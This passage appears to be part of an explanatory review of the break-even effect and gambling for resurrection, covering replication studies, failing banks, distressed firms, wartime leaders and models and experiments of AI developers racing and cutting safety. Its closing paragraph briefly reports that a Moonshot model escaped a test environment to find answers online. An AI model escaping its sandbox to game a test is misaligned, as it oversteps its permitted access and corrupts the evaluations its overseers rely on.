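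If the effect disappears with an even-chance lottery, Imas's explanation is incomplete. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a person who has lost €1 three times should still prefer another €1 bet on this lottery while the loss is open (a value of −5.4, against −5.9 for declining), but not once the account is closed (−0.5 against zero). A reference point that moves when people settle would therefore produce a realization effect here too. But a win would still leave the person €1.67 down, so someone who cared specifically about getting back to zero would have less reason to bet. The missing effect would then be evidence that people have a special liking for breaking even.

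In *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019), people could choose the kind of risk they took, and they tended to choose negatively skewed lotteries, which usually pay a little and occasionally lose a lot. They took less risk after a loss and more after a gain, and it made little difference whether the outcome was on paper or realized. A paper loss is therefore not enough to make people take more risk. The finding also makes the realization effect a poor explanation for Leeson's option sales, which had the same skew.

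### Planning to stop and carrying on

In these experiments, the researchers decided when people had to settle, but investors usually decide for themselves, and many keep a losing position open longer than they had planned. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, who mostly made short-term bets on currencies with borrowed money. For each position, the brokerage required them to set a loss limit and a gain limit at which it would close the position automatically. Customers could move the limits later or close the position themselves.

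When opening positions, 46% of traders most often set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, so that they would drop losers early and give winners time to grow. Another 32% most often did the reverse, and the rest usually kept the default of equal limits. Once a position was losing money, traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When a position was making money, they most often closed it before it reached the gain limit. After allowing for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than the loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points larger than the gain limit.

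Traders may have changed their minds because they had learned something about the market, so Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments with fair coin flips, where there was nothing to learn. More than 80% of participants planned to stop after a smaller loss than gain, and the average gain limit was over three times the average loss limit. Participants who could choose freely as they went along were instead more likely to stop after winning than after losing. The version published in 2025 reports the same pattern. Both versions find that more people agree to start gambling when they can commit to their plan. People were just as willing to start with non-binding limits as with binding ones, although most then broke their plans.

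Prospect theory can explain both why people plan to stop after a loss and why they then keep going. By the 1992 estimates, a single $10 coin flip scores −4.6. A plan to flip up to five times but stop at the first loss scores −2.2, because it adds a 1 in 32 chance of winning $50 and people give small chances too much weight. This is still worse than not playing, but longer series allow better plans. Once someone loses the first flip, stopping scores −17.1 and flipping one last time to get even scores −14.3, so continuing scores higher even though the plan was to stop.

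People still chased their losses on coin flips, which were not skewed. In a long series, several small wins can bring someone back to even, whereas participants in the experiments by Merkle and colleagues had only one round left. Loss chasing may depend on whether there is any way back to the starting point rather than on whether the next gamble is a long shot.

These results are good evidence that people keep taking risks after losses when they had planned to stop, but weaker evidence that they do so to break even. Moving a loss limit keeps an old bet going, much like holding on to a losing share, and people who dislike ending on a loss might carry on without any particular target. If they were trying to break even, they should tend to stop once they had recovered their losses.

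### The original problems in a larger sample

Most of Thaler and Johnson's students refused the $9 bet but took the break-even gamble. Both choices followed the same $30 loss, so whether the loss was settled can't explain the difference. If the difference is reliable, it must come from the gambles.

Li and Feldman registered their plans in advance. They then gave 504 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the three problems as Thaler had restated them in 1999. Each participant answered all three problems, and the wins and losses were hypothetical.

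| Problem | Original | Replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Won $30: took the $9 bet | 70% | 28% |
| Lost $30: took the $9 bet | 40% | 17% |
| Lost $30: took a 33% chance of $30 over a sure $10 | 60% | 24% |

Neither the house money effect nor the break-even effect appeared in its original form, because most people refused every gamble. Of the three results, only people's refusal of an ordinary bet after a loss replicated. Mental accounting did better overall. In *Mental accounting under the microscope*, the editor's recommendation of the study, Chambers (2025) counts support for 11 of the 17 problems that Li and Feldman tested, mixed support for three and none for three. Li and Feldman add that a multi-country team led by Priolo repeated many mental accounting experiments in 2023 and got very similar results. But this general support is little evidence for the break-even effect, because the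 break-even problem failed in a project where most of the others succeeded.

After a loss, more people took the break-even gamble than the $9 bet, as Thaler and Johnson would predict. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.005), but Li and Feldman added the comparison after seeing the other results. Their test statistics imply that only 86 people (17%) showed the full pattern of refusing the $9 bet and taking the break-even gamble, while 52 did the reverse, 33 took both and 333 took neither.

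Li and Feldman doubt that even this difference has much to do with breaking even. They think people were more likely avoiding the further loss that the $9 bet could cause. People might even have ignored the earlier loss completely. Without that loss, the formula would still make the break-even gamble a closer call than the $9 bet, so more people might take it. To rule this out, researchers would have to offer the same choice between $10 and a chance of $30 to people who had not just lost money, and the three problems include no such group.

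### Why the replication found so much less gambling

The participants may have been more cautious than Thaler and Johnson's MBA students. In their *Reply to PCIRR Stage 2 decision letter*, Li and Feldman note that they collected the data during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made people less willing to take risks. They also warn that an online American sample may not represent people elsewhere.

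General caution probably isn't the whole explanation. In another problem from the same project, 56% of participants chose an even chance of losing $200 over a sure loss of $100, compared with 64% in the original study. That share fell by 8 percentage points, while the share who took the break-even gamble fell by 36. These participants were still fairly willing to gamble when one option was a sure loss.

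The replication's participants were much more cautious about gains. Only 16% chose an even chance of $200 over a sure $100, close to the 24% who took the break-even gamble. Perhaps most of them treated the break-even problem as an ordinary choice between gains, because reading about a $30 loss didn't make them feel $30 down. Thaler and Johnson had taken care to make their students' losses real. If an imagined loss never enters a mental account, the replication provides little evidence about what people do after losing their own money.

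But the imagined losses did affect how people expected to feel. When Li and Feldman asked about losing $9, 82% said it would hurt less after winning $30, and 86% said it would hurt more after losing $30. These answers support two parts of Thaler and Johnson's editing rule, and the majorities were at least about as large as in the original studies. Yet only 28% took the $9 bet after an imagined win. People's ideas about how gains and losses combine seem to replicate better than the choices those ideas were supposed to explain.

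## The view that incentives explain it: banks, firms, states and AI developers

In the experiments by Imas and by Merkle and colleagues, participants who lost another bet paid for the loss themselves. The owners of a failing company often pay for only part of a further loss, so they can have good reason to gamble even if they don't care about getting back to even. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

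### A bank and a race

Suppose a bank has assets of 90 and debts of 100. It could close now or make a bet with equal chances of gaining 20 and losing 40. The owners are not personally liable for the bank's debts.

| | Assets | Creditors get | Owners get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close now | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Bet succeeds | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Bet fails | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Average result of the bet | 80 | 75 | 5 |

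The bet loses 10 on average, but the owners gain 5 because the creditors lose 15. No bias is needed to explain why the owners would take it.

The bank's history doesn't matter either. The same bet would appeal to the owners of a bank that had never lost anything but had assets of only 110. Closing would give them 10, while the bet would give them an even chance of 30 or nothing, an average of 15. If the bank had assets of 150, the owners would be risking their own money. The bet would leave them with either 70 or 10, an average of 40, which is less than the 50 they already had.

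In a winner-take-all race, a gamble can make sense even if nobody else bears the loss. Suppose a developer is 10 points behind near the end of a race for a prize of 100. Steady work will keep it 10 points behind, so it will win nothing. A shortcut has a 20% chance of gaining 15 points and an 80% chance of losing 15. The shortcut loses 9 points on average, but it raises the expected prize from zero to 20, and losing the race by 25 points is no worse than losing by 10. The leader would refuse the same shortcut because it will win without it. A developer that started 10 points behind has the same reason to gamble as one that has lost a lead.

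### How to tell the explanations apart

Both explanations predict that actors in trouble will gamble. The break-even effect predicts that they will favor gambles that could restore their old position, even if they would bear any further loss themselves and nothing else depended on getting even. If incentives are the cause, actors should gamble whenever they would not bear the losses, whether or not they have already lost something.

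The value of the gamble to the owners also depends on its size. Suppose the bank in the example started with assets of 120, so that its owners had a stake of 20, and can now choose among larger versions of the bet, each with an even chance of winning and an average loss of 10. A possible win of 20 is worth 5 to the owners, a win of 30 is worth 10 and a win of 40 is worth 15. Each extra 10 in the possible win adds 5 to the value, both below and above 30, the amount that would bring the bank back to 120.

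Owners who still judged outcomes against their original stake would value the bet differently. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, before any weighting of probabilities, raising the possible win from 20 to 30 adds 8.5 to the bet's felt value, while raising it from 30 to 40 adds only 3.8. Choosing bets just large enough to get even would therefore support the break-even effect, as with racetrack bettors, but most studies of organizations measure only whether risk goes up or down.

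### Failing banks

*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) examines the accounts of US commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, periods that each included a banking crisis. It counts a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures, its equity as a share of its assets and how large a shock to earnings that equity could absorb. Distressed banks were 18 to 19 percentage points more likely to fail within three years. The failure rate for all banks was about 2%.

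On average, these banks became more cautious. In the year after a quarter in distress, their equity ratios rose by 0.80 percentage points in the first period and 0.55 in the second. They slowed their lending, cut dividends and raised new capital. They lowered the interest they paid on deposits, whereas a bank that wanted to gamble might raise it to attract more money. Their earnings became less volatile and their share of bad loans fell.

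A few reckless banks may not show up in averages, and any bank that gambled and failed within the year would probably be missing from the comparison. Regulators may also have prevented some gambling. But distressed banks behaved similarly before and after the United States tightened its rules in 1991, so Ben-David and colleagues think other forces, such as managers' concern for their reputations, also matter. The earlier studies they review have mixed results. One found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own owners after the turmoil of August 2007, which looks like gambling. Another found that the Italian banks that recovered from large falls in profit had cut credit to their riskiest borrowers.

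These findings are a problem for both the incentive explanation and the break-even effect. The typical distressed bank did not gamble, even though its owners had an incentive to and it had a loss to recover.

Incentives seem to matter more when supervision is weak. In 1983, officials hurriedly moved the office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five southern states from Little Rock to Dallas. Only two of its supervisory agents moved with it. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) compares thrifts in those states with thrifts elsewhere that faced the same federal regulations. The thrifts that had lost their supervisors raised the share of their assets in risky real estate by up to 5 percentage points more than the others did. The extra risk taking stopped two years later, when supervisors arrived from other parts of the country.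 Nearby commercial banks, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern.

Kandrac and Schlusche found no evidence that thrifts took the extra risks because they had lost capital or expected to. We would expect this if incentives explain the risk taking. Thrifts had very little capital in the mid-1980s, and the government insured their deposits, so many owners were in much the same position as the owners of the bank with assets of 110. Past losses may help explain why thrifts had so little capital, but they don't seem to explain why risk rose where the supervisors had left.

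### Firms near bankruptcy

In 1980, the management scholar Edward Bowman reported that within most industries, companies with lower average profits also had more variable profits. This became known as Bowman's paradox because investors usually expect higher returns for taking more risk. Some researchers explained it with prospect theory, suggesting that managers of struggling companies gamble to get back to a normal level of profit.

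The paradox is weak evidence for this, because one very bad year lowers a company's average profit and makes its profits more variable. A company that earns 10% a year for four years and loses 40% in the fifth has an average return of zero and very uneven returns, even if its managers never decided to take more risk.

Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, used a natural experiment in which firms' debt burdens changed for reasons outside their control. Firms reduced the risk of their investments as they approached distress. The reduction was most common among firms with bank loans or debt due soon, and it also occurred in firms whose bank loans had strict covenants, conditions that give lenders more power if a borrower's finances deteriorate. Creditors who might have to pay for a gamble seem able to discourage it.

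Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, reached the opposite conclusion from 40 years of data. Firms normally have reason to delay investment when the future is very uncertain. Distressed firms instead invested more when volatility was high, and their investments created less value at those times. Both results make sense if shareholders were taking risks with their creditors' money.

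A study of hurricanes by Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa may explain part of the disagreement. After a hurricane, moderately distressed firms shut down low-risk parts of their business, which left them with a riskier mix, and they later failed at unusually high rates. Highly distressed firms did not do this, and data on broken covenants suggest that creditors had stopped them. But creditors would also stop managers who only wanted to win back their losses, so the pattern doesn't show why the moderately distressed firms took more risk.

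### Leaders at war

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to heads of state, who usually know more than their voters about how a foreign intervention is going. Suppose a leader will lose office after any defeat, large or small. A leader who accepts poor peace terms is certain to be removed, while one who fights on has, say, a 10% chance of winning and staying in power. The leader then has a reason to continue, even if the country would be better off stopping. Voters who punish failure may therefore discourage reckless wars but also encourage leaders to prolong wars they are losing.

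Political scientists such as Jack Levy and Rose McDermott have used prospect theory to explain similar choices. In *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998), McDermott argued that President Carter approved the dangerous attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980 because he saw himself as already losing at home and abroad. This is plausible, but Carter also faced an election that November, and a successful rescue might have saved his presidency. He therefore had an incentive to take the risk whether or not he wanted to recover what he had lost.

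Incentives and prospect theory are easier to separate as explanations when many politicians face the same choice. *Gambling for Re-election* (2024) uses leaked information about how German members of parliament voted in a 2021 contest to lead the country's center-right parties. A 10-point fall in a member's chance of re-election was associated with a 2.9-point rise in the chance of backing the riskier candidate. These members had not yet lost anything, so incentives are the simpler explanation. A supporter of prospect theory could reply that members who thought of their seats as their own already felt the expected defeat as a loss.

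### Models of AI races

AI developers may finish sooner if they take fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this as a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

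When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To draw level, the second team must choose a safety level of s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected score is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

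In this version, the laggard never wins but still makes the race more dangerous, because the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capabilities, weaker teams choose less safety. With two teams and enmity of 1, for example, each team's safety level is half its capability, for capabilities up to 2.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind cuts corners if it is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it is far behind or only moderately hostile, it holds back unless it catches up. This matches the race example, where the laggard gambled only because the shortcut could put it ahead.

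In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. If the states are nearly level, both tend to race. If one is well ahead, it may pause for fear of catastrophe while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race to build AGI, or human-level AI, even when they expect to be worse off for achieving it.

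All of these models assume rational players. They show that a laggard could cut safety without any special wish to get even, but they can't rule out that wish in real developers. They also focus on how far behind a player is, not on whether it was once ahead.

### An experiment with laggards

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants, who played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points. Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback that wiped out their earnings, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

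Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analyses of 338 players, those who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. This result is fragile, as it was significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates suggest the reverse, that players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The opponent's last move predicted choices much more reliably, as players often answered Unsafe with Unsafe.

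Even a strong result would not have been evidence of a break-even effect. The setback could hit only players who won or tied, so a player who expected to lose risked little by choosing Unsafe. The game therefore gave players who were behind an incentive to take risks whether or not they cared about catching up.

### What "even" means for an AI developer

The break-even effect requires a position to return to. For a developer that has lost a lead, this is presumably first place. Until the race is over, its managers may regard the lost lead as a paper loss, and the realization effect would predict more risk taking after such a loss. A developer that has never led has no lead to recover, although its managers may feel they are losing if they expected to be first. They might also think of "even" in terms of money, especially if the company has spent billions more than it has earned.

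The break-even effect is hard to test if the reference point can be chosen afterwards, because almost any gamble then looks like an attempt to get even. A more useful test would compare two developers that are equally far behind and have similar finances, only one of which used to lead. If incentives alone explain risk taking, the two should behave alike, whereas the break-even effect would lead the former leader to take more risk.

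Meta is a possible example of a developer that lost ground. Its Llama models had been among the best that anyone could download, but Llama 4 had a disappointing reception in April 2025. In June, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence team. Meta may have wanted to regain its old position, but the value of winning the race could also explain the spending. Meta was not gambling for resurrection, because it had a very profitable advertising business and its own shareholders would bear the loss. The purchase is also weak evidence about whether Meta became less careful about safety.

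The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made a more cautious choice while trying to catch up. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to let anyone download the model, after which nobody could recall it. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The cuts put the released version behind a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%.

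Moonshot's choice is evidence against the idea that laggards always sacrifice safety to catch up, although the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had solved 33.3%. It is weaker evidence against the break-even effect, because Moonshot was trying to reach the best closed models rather than regain a lead over them. Moonshot's incentives also differed from those in the race models. The White House had accused it in July of using banned chips, and in August its previous model had drawn scrutiny for escaping a test environment to find answers online. Moonshot therefore had reason to appear careful, and most customers who wanted help with coding probably didn't need the hacking skills it gave up.
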